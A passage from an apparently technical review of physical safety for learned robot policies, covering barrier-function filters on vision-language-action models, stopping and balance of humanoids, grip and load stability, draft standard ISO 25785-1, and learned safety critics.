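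If the policy's command points straight at the vase, it has no sideways component for the filter to keep. The gripper then slows and stops in front of the vase, because the filter only computes the safe command closest to the original and doesn't plan a path around the obstacle.

### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

A barrier-function filter attached to a VLA policy corrects each proposed movement before the robot executes it. The filter needs the shapes and positions of obstacles, which the policy doesn't output. It must also distinguish obstacles from the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

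Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present a filter called AEGIS that handles this in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. Software discards stray points and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the rest. Another ellipsoid of fixed size covers the gripper.
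4. A quadratic program corrects each movement. Its h is the signed distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane separates the two.

The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 2% of the control cycle.

To test it, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version is run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The policy was π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence.

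When the arm could both move and rotate its gripper, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%. Avoiding collisions helped because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide or block the target. But in the group of longest tasks, task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. They attribute the failures in the remaining 31% of runs mostly to identifying the wrong object, getting its position wrong or making an ellipsoid too small. The step that discards stray points removes the farthest 20%, which can leave part of the obstacle outside its ellipsoid and violate the proof's assumption. AEGIS does not protect the rest of the arm, which sometimes hits things too.

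### Using the policy's attention to find obstacles

AEGIS uses its vision-language model only at the start of a run because the model is slow, so it doesn't update the obstacle's position if the obstacle moves. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the slow model by using information from inside the policy. A VLA policy contains many *attention heads*, small components that weight the parts of an image by their relevance. They found one in π0.5 that reliably gives a high weight to the object the robot is about to approach.

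The KNOWS filter tracks every movable object in the scene. It treats the object with the most attention as the target and all the others as obstacles. If no object clearly has the most attention, it treats them all as obstacles. Each step takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

Park, Zhang and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that had the true obstacle position at the start but never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the results were:

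| Obstacles | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed obstacle | Collisions, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

When obstacles were moving, 56% of runs using KNOWS succeeded without a collision, compared with 26% of runs using the fixed filter.

The safety filter in KNOWS is only partly independent of the policy it checks, because it uses the policy's attention to decide which objects to treat as obstacles. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, such as a knife it should have left alone, its attention will probably be on that object too, and the filter will stop treating it as an obstacle. Park, Zhang and colleagues also simplified the test for separating two ellipsoids, and they describe the result as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

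*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the constraint into how the policy generates actions. This safeguard works only with access to the model's internals, so it can't replace an external tester.

### Safe action spaces

Some constraints need no obstacle detection because engineers can write them down in advance. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, tested such constraints on a robot arm playing air hockey. The arm had to keep its mallet on the table surface, avoid hitting the table and stay within its joint limits. The proposed actions came from Octo, an open general-purpose policy that the researchers trained further on the game.

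Their method, ATACOM, treats the safe configurations as a surface and converts every action the policy outputs into a motion along that surface. An action that would push the mallet down into the table becomes one that slides it across the table. The method requires a model of the same form as the equation for dx/dt above, and constraints that are smooth functions of the state.

With this layer, Octo stayed within the constraints on the physical robot. Without it, the robot violated them heavily, so training only on safe demonstrations had not made the policy safe. Further training increased the violations, and success remained lower than with the layer. The test involved one game with a fixed table, and Tölle and colleagues note that writing down all the constraints for a less controlled scene can be demanding.

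### Guarding the arm as well as the gripper

AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper, but the forearm can knock over a glass while the gripper reaches past it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS with five guarded ellipsoids that cover the gripper, the wrist and the forearm. Three of them overlap along the forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the quadratic program, but solving it on a laptop processor still takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps.

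The filter also follows the obstacle as it moves. Every five steps, it tracks a set of points on the obstacle from image to image and moves the ellipsoid with them, because finding the obstacle again in every image would be slow. The ellipsoid keeps its original shape and orientation.

Agarwal tested the filter with π0.5 in simulation under six conditions, with 624 runs per condition. The obstacle stood still, circled with a radius of 25 mm, moved back and forth over 300 mm, or moved away by 50, 150 or 300 mm and stopped. Moving obstacles travelled at 50 mm per second. A run counted as a collision if anything other than its own planned motion displaced the obstacle by more than 1 mm. *Safe success* means the robot completed the task without a collision.

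| Obstacle's motion | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, AEGIS | Collisions, multi-link | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, multi-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 83.49% | 22.76% | 21.15% | 14.74% | 52.40% |
| Circle, 25 mm | 78.85% | 38.14% | 33.65% | 18.59% | 48.72% |
| Back and forth, 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 36.54% | 37.18% | 51.92% |
| Away, 50 mm | 72.76% | 42.47% | 25.32% | 23.88% | 44.07% |
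| Away, 150 mm | 53.04% | 40.22% | 24.52% | 39.58% | 49.04% |
| Away, 300 mm | 45.99% | 29.17% | 22.44% | 42.15% | 56.41% |
| Mean | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% | 29.35% | 50.43% |

On average, the filter cut collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised safe success from 29.35% to 50.43%. Task success, whether safe or not, was 62.93% without the filter and 61.38% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its gain in safe success over AEGIS's 44.90% was not statistically significant.

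The 1 mm threshold is strict enough to count very light disturbances. The robot itself touched the obstacle in 53.85% of runs without the filter and 13.17% with it. In tests with stationary obstacles, the remaining collisions were also milder, and the typical displacement fell from 147.7 mm to 32.5 mm when the filter guarded the whole set of links.

Agarwal also ran the filter on a small physical arm, the SO-101, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The arm completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without, a difference too small to interpret.

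An object the robot is carrying must also be kept from colliding with obstacles. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) cover the surface of the whole arm with sample points and add more around any object in the gripper. They compute h by solving Poisson's equation. The solution is zero at the surface of every obstacle and rises in the free space between, like a stretched sheet pinned down at the obstacles. On SafeLIBERO, their filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of runs, compared with 23.1% for π0.5 alone and 73.0% for AEGIS, which they reran under the same rules. Without the points around the held object, their filter avoided collisions in 76.7% of runs.

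### Why collisions remain

In theory, a barrier filter allows no collisions at all. Its guarantee has several conditions, and deployed systems relax nearly all of them:

- *The robot starts in the safe set.* An object that the robot picks up is already touching the table, so it starts outside. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on the barrier condition to bring it back inside.
- *The filter has the exact state and shapes.* Agarwal estimates both from camera images. In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model's description led the filter to guard the wrong object. (A later section covers such perception errors.)
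- *The model covers every part that could collide.* Agarwal's filter leaves out the elbow and upper arm.
- *The robot moves as the model predicts.* The filter corrects the gripper's motion and estimates how the forearm will follow, but the arm's own controller may move the joints differently.
- *The condition holds at every instant.* The robot holds each command for 50 milliseconds, and nothing checks the condition in between.
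- *The condition includes the obstacle's motion.* Agarwal's filter updates the obstacle's position but treats it as stationary between updates. Wilkinson and colleagues include its motion in dh/dt.
- *A permitted command always exists.* With several constraints and limited motors, there may be none.

In one of Agarwal's experiments, the obstacle moved away by 300 mm, and collisions occurred in 22.44% of runs with the filter. Giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and true motion reduced this only to 18.43%. Most of the collisions in that test must therefore have had causes other than perception errors, so better cameras alone would not prevent them. For these reasons, Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and does not claim a guarantee.

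### When the program has no solution

If no command satisfies all the constraints, Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original action and records the event. This is the opposite of the fail-safe rule, and it leaves the robot unprotected when it may need protection most.

When the warehouse robot is 0.4 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.2 m/s, h is −0.05 m. With a gain of 2, the condition requires braking at 1.73 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 1.6 m/s². If the filter allows the proposed acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.36 m/s. Under full braking, it would still hit the obstacle, but at 0.4 m/s.

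Park, Zhang and colleagues use an emergency stop in such cases, setting the commanded movement to zero. That is a better default, although a stationary arm can't get out of the way of an approaching object. Another approach adds a *slack variable*, which lets the program break the constraint by some amount, with a penalty. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses one in a filter that corrects a whole action chunk at once. If the penalty is high enough and the program includes the braking limits, it selects full braking in the aisle. With slack, the program always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe, so the robot should record any use of the slack and treat it as a violation.

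### What filtering costs the task

In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.50% to 21.94% when the filter guarded the arm. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a similar effect in another simulated benchmark. Its filter reduced the share of runs with a safety violation to 6.1%, but the share that succeeded without a violation rose only from 25.3% to 25.6%.

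Part of the reason is that the barrier filter used by Römer and colleagues pushed the arm outside the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues saw the same problem when AEGIS lifted the gripper unusually high to clear an obstacle, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically. Wilkinson and colleagues also observed runs in which the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

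Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, try to guide the robot around an obstacle and back to its path. If an obstacle blocks the path implied by the policy's action chunk, their filter plots a detour with three points: one before the obstacle, one beyond it and one where the robot rejoins its path. The quadratic program then favors commands that follow the detour, while still enforcing the barrier condition. The safe success rate was 49.69%, compared with 47.19% for AEGIS. With 320 runs per method, the difference is eight runs, which could easily be chance.

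Training the policy with the filter in place may be a more effective remedy. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three carriers moving a shared load through gates, corridors and a maze in nine simulated scenarios. The policies were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, so the results may not transfer to VLA models.

| Method | Task success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Runs with a dropped load |
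|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter added | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| SAGE, trained with the filter | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

The filter removed 98.5% of the collision steps but lowered the success rate by eight percentage points. SAGE recovered that loss while keeping the same filter during execution. Its success rate was 3.7 points higher than the unfiltered policy's, a difference within the variation between runs.

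Training through a filter is hard because the filter hides the policy's mistakes. In the aisle, it turns proposals to accelerate at 0.5 and at 1.0 m/s² into the same braking at 0.67 m/s², so the policy gets no signal that the larger acceleration was worse. During training, Li and colleagues therefore also pass the proposals through a softer version that penalises violations instead of removing them. With a penalty of strength κ, the softer version shrinks a change in the forbidden direction to 1/(1 + κ) of its size, so κ = 4 leaves a fifth of the change for the policy to learn from. The exact filter still determines what the robots do. A separate part of the method aligns what each carrier learns with the team's interest.

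With the softer version alone, the share of the policy's proposed actions that broke a constraint fell from 24.2% to 12.4%. The filter therefore had fewer actions to correct, and its corrections became smaller. Some collisions remained because the guarantee applies to a model that predicts one step ahead, and the real motion can differ from the prediction.

The filter more than doubled the share of runs in which the carriers dropped the load, perhaps because corrections that kept them clear of the walls also pulled them out of step with each other. SAGE did not fully reverse this increase. Even after training with the filter, the carriers dropped the load more often than they had without any filter.

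## Stability: balance, tipping and control

A robot can avoid every collision and still fall over or drop what it is carrying, as the load carriers in the SAGE experiments did. Engineers call both problems instability, and they use the same word for a controller that keeps overshooting its target. IEEE (2025), an engineering association whose study group reviewed standards for humanoid robots, found that current standards have no consistent definition of stability. A tester needs a separate check for each meaning:

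- *Balance* means that the robot's body does not fall. The tester checks that the robot stays upright during the action and can come to rest afterwards.
- *Control stability* means that the controller brings the robot back to its target after a disturbance. The tester checks that a measure of the remaining error shrinks from step to step.
- *Load stability* means that a held or placed object stays put. The tester compares the forces on the object with the available friction and support.

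A robot arm bolted to the floor can't fall, but it may still swing back and forth around its target or lose its grip on a box.

### Tipping on wheels

The *support polygon* is the area inside a string pulled tight around all the points where the robot touches the floor. For a robot with four wheels, it is roughly the rectangle between them. A stationary robot stays upright if its centre of mass is above this area.

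During braking, the robot's mass tends to keep moving forward, which puts more load on the front wheels. The *zero-moment point* is the point on the floor where gravity and this forward tendency balance, so that they don't tip the robot either way. Suppose a robot of mass m, with its centre of mass at height z, brakes at a rate b on a level floor. If the zero-moment point lies a distance s ahead of the centre of mass, the two turning effects are equal when mgs = mbz, so

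s = zb/g,

where g is 9.81 m/s². The robot doesn't tip as long as the zero-moment point stays inside the support polygon.

Suppose the warehouse robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m high and 0.25 m behind the front edge of support. Braking at 1.6 m/s² moves the zero-moment point forward by 0.9 × 1.6/9.81 = 0.15 m, which leaves 0.10 m to spare. As a constraint, c = zb/g − 0.25 = −0.10 m, so the action passes. The limit is

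b = 0.25 × 9.81/0.9 = 2.7 m/s².

Harder braking lifts the rear wheels and starts to tip the robot. The same formula applies to a turn of radius r at speed v, with v²/r in place of b. If the side edges are also 0.25 m from the centre of mass, the robot starts to tip at 1.2 m/s when the turn radius is below 0.53 m.

The tipping limit also restricts the emergency stop that the collision test relies on. With brakes capable of 3 m/s², the stopping formula would give 0.74 m instead of 0.95 m, but braking that hard would tip the robot towards the person in its path. The collision test must therefore use the braking rate the robot can achieve without tipping, even if its brakes are stronger.

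That rate changes with the load. Suppose the robot weighs 80 kg and holds a 20 kg box 1.4 m above the floor and 0.3 m beyond the front edge. The combined centre of mass is 1.0 m high and only 0.14 m behind the edge, so the limit falls to 1.37 m/s². The usual braking at 1.6 m/s² would tip the robot. Gentler braking raises the stopping distance to 1.02 m, and the tester must lower the speed or have the arm pull the box in first. A wrong estimate of the box's weight can therefore make the collision test wrong too.

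IEEE reports that R15.08-1, a US standard for industrial mobile robots, requires stable operation during travel. However, the standard covers tipping only when it is caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

### The capture point

A walking robot often has only one foot on the floor, so its support polygon is small. It can also create a new one by taking a step. Engineers often describe its balance with the *linear inverted pendulum*, a model that places all the robot's mass at one point, at a constant height z, on top of a weightless leg. If the mass is at x and the foot presses on the floor at p, then

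d²x/dt² = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/z).

The further the mass is ahead of the foot, the faster it accelerates away. Now let v be the speed of the mass and define

ξ = x + v/ω.

Differentiating gives dξ/dt = v + ω(x − p) = ω(ξ − p). If the foot presses exactly at ξ, this derivative is zero, so ξ stays still and the centre of mass comes to rest above it. The point ξ is called the *capture point*, which *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) describes as the place where the robot must step to stop a fall. For a humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, ω is 3.30 per second, so when it is moving at 1.2 m/s the capture point is 1.2/3.30 = 0.36 m ahead of the centre of mass.

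If the foot presses anywhere else, the gap between ξ and p doubles every 0.21 seconds. A robot can therefore be about to fall while its centre of mass is still above its foot. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) points out that learned balance controllers have mostly tracked only the position of the centre of mass and left out the term v/ω. In the paper's simulated tests, eight published general-purpose humanoid policies all failed to hold a clean one-legged stance. The paper's own policy takes the capture point as an input and runs on a physical robot.

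### How many steps to stop

If the capture point is inside the support polygon, the robot can stop without taking a step. Otherwise, the tester has to work out how many steps the robot needs to stop.

Suppose the front of the humanoid's foot is 0.15 m ahead of its centre of mass, and a step takes 0.3 seconds. At 1.2 m/s, the capture point is 0.21 m beyond the front of the foot. During one step, this gap grows by a factor of e^(3.30 × 0.3) = 2.7, to 0.57 m. What happens next depends on how far each step can move the front edge of support:

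- With steps of up to 0.6 m, the robot stops after one step.
- With steps of up to 0.4 m, the gap is 0.17 m after one step and 0.07 m after two, and the third step closes it.
- With steps of up to 0.3 m, the gap is 0.27 m after one step and 0.44 m after two. It keeps growing, and the robot falls.

In this model, a robot limited to 0.4 m steps can't stop if it is moving faster than 1.28 m/s. At 1.2 m/s, it needs about 1.1 m to stop, while the wheeled robot needs only 0.45 m. Before passing an action, the tester should check that the robot could stop within a permitted number of steps and that the floor for those steps is clear.

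The model leaves out swinging arms, changes in height, slipping feet and uneven ground. IEEE also notes that most balance measures, including the capture point, describe only the present moment, so a tester has to predict them over the whole planned motion.

Developers have used the capture point more in training than in testing. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* rewards a policy according to the signed distance between the capture point and the edge of the area under the feet. This distance is negative inside the area, so a tester could use it as a constraint. *HULK* (2026) builds a barrier function from the capture point but uses it to correct commands only during training, so the finished policy runs without a filter.

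*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested safety filters on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid performing a karate chop. It compared no filter, a filter based on the robot's motion, a filter that also models forces, and both filters together. In simulation, the force-based filter was the least restrictive that kept the robot safe. On the physical robot, the filter's performance also depended on delays, sensor noise and errors in the assumed friction and inertia.

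### Stopping without falling

Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but it may make a humanoid fall over. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which depends on working motors, sensors and software.

Engineers can certify the part of an ordinary machine that cuts its power. In the reference design the paper cites, this part consists of two monitored switches, with about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. A humanoid relies on its balance controller instead, and nobody has established a comparable failure rate for that controller.

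Stopping too abruptly can also cause a fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally can't freeze and must first put the foot down at a capture point.

In tests on a G1, the robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and the full response, from sensor to standstill, took up to about 1.1 seconds. The engineers also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, it reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With only 12 trials, the true fall rate could still be about 20%. The paper does not yet report reliability results for stops triggered by a person entering the area.

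Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes such a fall in an earlier version of its humanoid Digit, which had an external safety controller and fell if it lost communication with that controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a *category 1 stop*. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, this stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then removes the power. Cutting power at that point is safe only if the robot has reached a posture it can hold without power. IEEE warns that even a humanoid with locked joints may be unstable. Agility Robotics' deployed Digits work behind physical barriers.

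IEEE suggests, as an example, keeping people out of a zone around a robot that might fall, with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its current speed and direction. For a robot 1.6 m tall, the zone would keep people at least 1.6 m away even when the robot is standing still.

### Predicting whether a stop would work

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 humanoid could stop safely from its current state. They recorded the robot's states as it picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across the work area and released it. In simulation, they triggered the emergency stop from many of these states and labelled a state safe if the robot reached a stable standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They concentrated the training on states where earlier versions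 of the network had made mistakes.

On five new recordings from the physical robot, the network missed 5.9% of the unsafe states and falsely rejected 30.0% of the safe ones. The correct answers for these recordings also came from simulated stops, so the test doesn't show how often a real stop would succeed.

Most of the unsafe stops in simulation were collisions of the upper body while the legs stood still. The stopping controller raised the arms without taking nearby objects into account. The results are therefore mainly evidence about such collisions, and less about falls. When the researchers increased the simulated floor friction, the robot began to trip over the edges of its feet, and the share of unsafe states the network recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

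With a more cautious threshold, the network caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but rejected 38% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, a reliability level for safety functions. However, IEEE explains that these levels are based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which can't be determined from accuracy on a set of simulated states. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, which shares three authors with the study, also concludes that a learned monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

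### Predicting falls and falling safely

Other monitors are designed to detect a fall early enough for a different controller to prevent it. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) tested one on the robot Digit as it was pushed while standing still. In 200 simulated tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and predicted falls 1.17 seconds ahead on average. Switching to a recovery controller prevented 97% of the falls.

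They then pushed the physical robot with a pole in 13 runs. The average predicted warning time was 1.04 seconds. The recovery controller took over at every alarm, so nobody could tell which alarms were false.

The original monitor was trained only on pushes to the middle of the robot's back. In simulation, its false alarm rate rose to 13% when the pushes came from the side. Further training with 400 sideways pushes brought the overall rate close to zero, so training has to include the kinds of disturbance the robot will meet.

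A robot that can't avoid a fall can still control how it lands. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, combined a fall predictor with a policy trained to protect the robot's head, hands and joints. To train the predictor, they used pushes, slips, trips, delays and faulty sensors to cause falls in 81,920 simulated runs. They left out of the training data the period between stable walking and certain falling, when the correct label is unclear.

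The predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. It makes 50 predictions a second, so it would make 108 false predictions an hour if normal walking were as difficult as the test data. It raised no false alarms in the push tests on the physical robot.

Meng and colleagues compared the protective policy with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls:

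| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Average peak joint torque | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Let the joints give way with damping | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

SafeFall's headline reductions, 68.3% in contact force and 78.4% in joint torque, are relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. On a physical G1, peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 22.1% lower than with damping. This is consistent with an 18% reduction in a similar measure in simulation, but much smaller than the headline figures. SafeFall works reliably only on nearly flat ground, and its training penalises damage to the robot but not injury to a person beneath it.

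Switching the motors off is also a poor way to handle a fall. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot with no motor torque did worst on all three measures of damage. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) found the highest accelerations and joint forces when the robot simply collapsed. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) adds soft padding and trains the robot to turn so the padded parts hit the ground first.

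### Lyapunov functions

A controller can be unstable even when the robot is in no danger of falling. Suppose a gripper is 1 cm from its target. Its controller commands a speed of k times the error towards the target and holds each command for T seconds. The next error is

e_next = (1 − kT)e.

At 20 commands a second, a gain k of 50 per second turns an error of 1 cm into −1.5 cm, then 2.25 cm, so the gripper swings wider with each command. The error shrinks only if k is below 2/T, where T is the time between commands. That limit is 40 per second here. At six commands a second, roughly the speed of OpenVLA, k would have to stay below 12 per second.

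A *Lyapunov function* V generalises this reasoning. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the robot moves under its controller. For the gripper, V = e² works whenever k is below the limit. The tester predicts the next state and requires

V(x_next) − V(x) < 0.

Engineers can use a Lyapunov function V to prove, without solving the robot's equations of motion, that the robot returns to its target. A *control Lyapunov function* is used when the command has not yet been chosen. It requires that in every state other than the target, at least one available command makes V decrease. A safety filter can then choose whichever of these commands is closest to the proposed one.

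Barrier functions, by contrast, only keep the robot inside a safe set. A robot standing still far from its target satisfies a barrier condition but fails the Lyapunov condition because it makes no progress. If a person is in the way, a robot moving straight toward its target may satisfy the Lyapunov condition while violating the barrier condition. Engineers can put both conditions into the same quadratic program. If they conflict, the program should relax the Lyapunov condition, so that the robot arrives late rather than hitting someone.

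Most proofs cover only some starting states. The *region of attraction* contains all the states from which the robot returns to its target. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) shows how to find a certified part of this region. Software first proves that the Lyapunov function V falls at every step from any state in a region X, except the target. It then finds c*, the lowest value of V among the states outside X that the robot could reach from X in one step. The certified part consists of the states in X where V is below c*. A robot that starts in one of these states can't leave X, because V would have to rise.

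### Certifying a neural controller

A neural network can learn a Lyapunov function from sample states, but *Hyperlyve* (2026) points out that meeting the conditions at those samples doesn't guarantee them in between. A verifier therefore has to cover every state in the region. *Hyperlyve* divides the region into pieces on which the network is linear and checks each piece. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together, so that verification is more likely to succeed.

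Near the target, V barely changes, so small numerical errors can invalidate the proof. Some earlier methods therefore excluded a small area around the target. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that also covers this area.

The certified systems are small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a formal proof for a neural controller that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball in the air, a system with three state variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem for a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. To make the problem easier to verify, its designers replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network, so a proof applies to that network, not directly to a drone.

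A G1 has 29 joints, so its joint angles and speeds alone make up 58 variables, and its feet repeatedly make and break contact with the floor. A VLA policy also takes camera images as input, so a proof would need a model of what the cameras show in every state. For such robots, certifying a small fallback controller is more realistic than certifying the policy that proposes actions.

### Held and placed objects

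When two fingers hold an object by friction, the grip must support its weight and any acceleration. If each finger presses with force N and the friction coefficient is μ, an object of mass m stays in place when

2μN ≥ m√((g + a_v)² + a_h²),

where a_v is the upward acceleration and a_h the horizontal acceleration along the fingers' surfaces.

In the earlier shelf example, the gripper could squeeze a jar with up to 40 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, friction can resist up to 32 newtons. Holding a 3 kg jar stationary takes 29.4 newtons, and braking at 1.6 m/s² raises this only to 29.8. But lifting the jar with an upward acceleration of 1 m/s² takes 32.4 newtons, so the jar slips. The tester can slow the lift, but if the jar actually weighs 3.5 kg, it slips even when the arm is still. A robot can reduce this risk by lifting the object a few millimetres and measuring its weight before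 continuing. If the fingers hold the object away from its centre of mass, the tester must also check that it won't rotate in the grip.

A loose box on the robot slides if the robot brakes harder than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between them. Braking at 1.6 m/s² without sliding therefore requires a coefficient of at least 0.16. The box can also tip, and the formula for wheeled robots applies to it too. A box 1 m tall and 30 cm deep, with its centre of mass in the middle, tips at 2.9 m/s². The load may therefore set a lower braking limit than the robot does.

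Before releasing an object, the tester checks that its centre of mass will be above the surface that supports it. If an evenly filled box is 40 cm deep, more than half its depth (20 cm) must be on the shelf. If its contents could shift the centre of mass outwards by 5 cm, more than 25 cm must be on the shelf. The gripper can then loosen slightly and tighten again if the box starts to move.

IEEE cites ISO/TR 20218-1, a technical report on robot grippers, under which a loss of power should not cause a robot to lose its load. A gripper that stays closed without power meets this condition on a fixed arm, but a humanoid that loses power may fall with its load. IEEE proposes testing humanoids with loads of different weights, sizes and centres of mass, and recording how often the robots fall.

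### What draft ISO 25785-1 covers

The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ISO, these include two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots, with or without arms. According to a notice from MTA, a British trade association, the draft should fill a gap in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

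The draft covers all significant hazards during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it should cover falls after a power failure, a push or a badly timed stop. ISO's public summary doesn't give a minimum balance margin, a maximum stopping time or a way to test them. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

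Standards for balancing robots need measurable limits. IEEE argues that they can't require a robot never to fall, so they need to set an acceptable level of risk, specify how far ahead the robot must predict its own stability, and cover what it does once it is falling.

The draft also excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid, where a spill could be worse than the fall. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces. The draft applies only where public access is restricted or prohibited, so it would cover a humanoid in a closed warehouse but not the same robot in a shop full of customers.

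## Learned safety criteria: dangers nobody wrote down

A robot carrying an open cup of coffee can keep its distance from everyone, stay balanced and hold the cup firmly, and still spill the coffee. Spilling depends on how full the cup is and how the liquid moves, and engineers have no simple formula for it that a robot could evaluate from its camera images. They also have none for tearing a bag, or for knocking over a glass by pushing a plate into it. A minimum distance doesn't help when the task is to hand a knife to a small child.

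People usually recognise these dangers when they see them, so engineers can collect examples and use them to train a model, called a *learned safety criterion*. The model takes in the proposed action and a description of the situation, which may be measured distances, camera images or text. Each training example has a label that says whether it was safe or unsafe, or how dangerous it was. The labels can come from people who watch recordings, from a simulator that records every collision, or from an exact calculation that is too slow to run on the robot.

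The model usually outputs a single score q, where a higher value means more danger. With a threshold q_max, the score becomes a constraint like any other:

c(a, s) = q(s, a) − q_max.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed actions would spill the coffee. With a threshold of 0.5, the tester might stop 16 of them and refuse 30 safe actions. With a threshold of 0.2, it might stop 19 but refuse 150 safe actions. Moving the threshold only trades missed violations for false rejections, and reducing both takes a better model. The threshold also has no physical meaning of its own. Engineers can interpret a distance limit of 0.3 m before any test, but a score of 0.3 means little until they have compared the model's scores with what actually happened. (The next section covers this calibration.)

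### Critics that look ahead

A spill may become unavoidable some time before it happens, so the tester needs a score for the future as well as the present. A *safety critic* estimates the chance of a later violation if the robot takes action a now and then continues under its usual policy. A common way to train one is to move its score towards the target

q(s, a) = c′ + (1 − c′) γ q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, c′ is 1 if s′ is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is a factor slightly below 1. If the action causes a violation, its target is 1. Otherwise, its target is the next action's score multiplied by γ. Over many recordings, high scores spread backwards from the violations to the actions that led to them.

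The score is not quite a probability, because γ lowers it for later collisions. With γ = 0.95, an action that is certain to cause a collision on the tenth step scores 0.95⁹ = 0.63. If the collision comes on the twentieth step, the action scores 0.38, and a threshold of 0.5 would let it pass. At 20 actions a second, the twentieth step is one second away. The warehouse robot needs that whole second to react and brake, so this tester would stop it too late.

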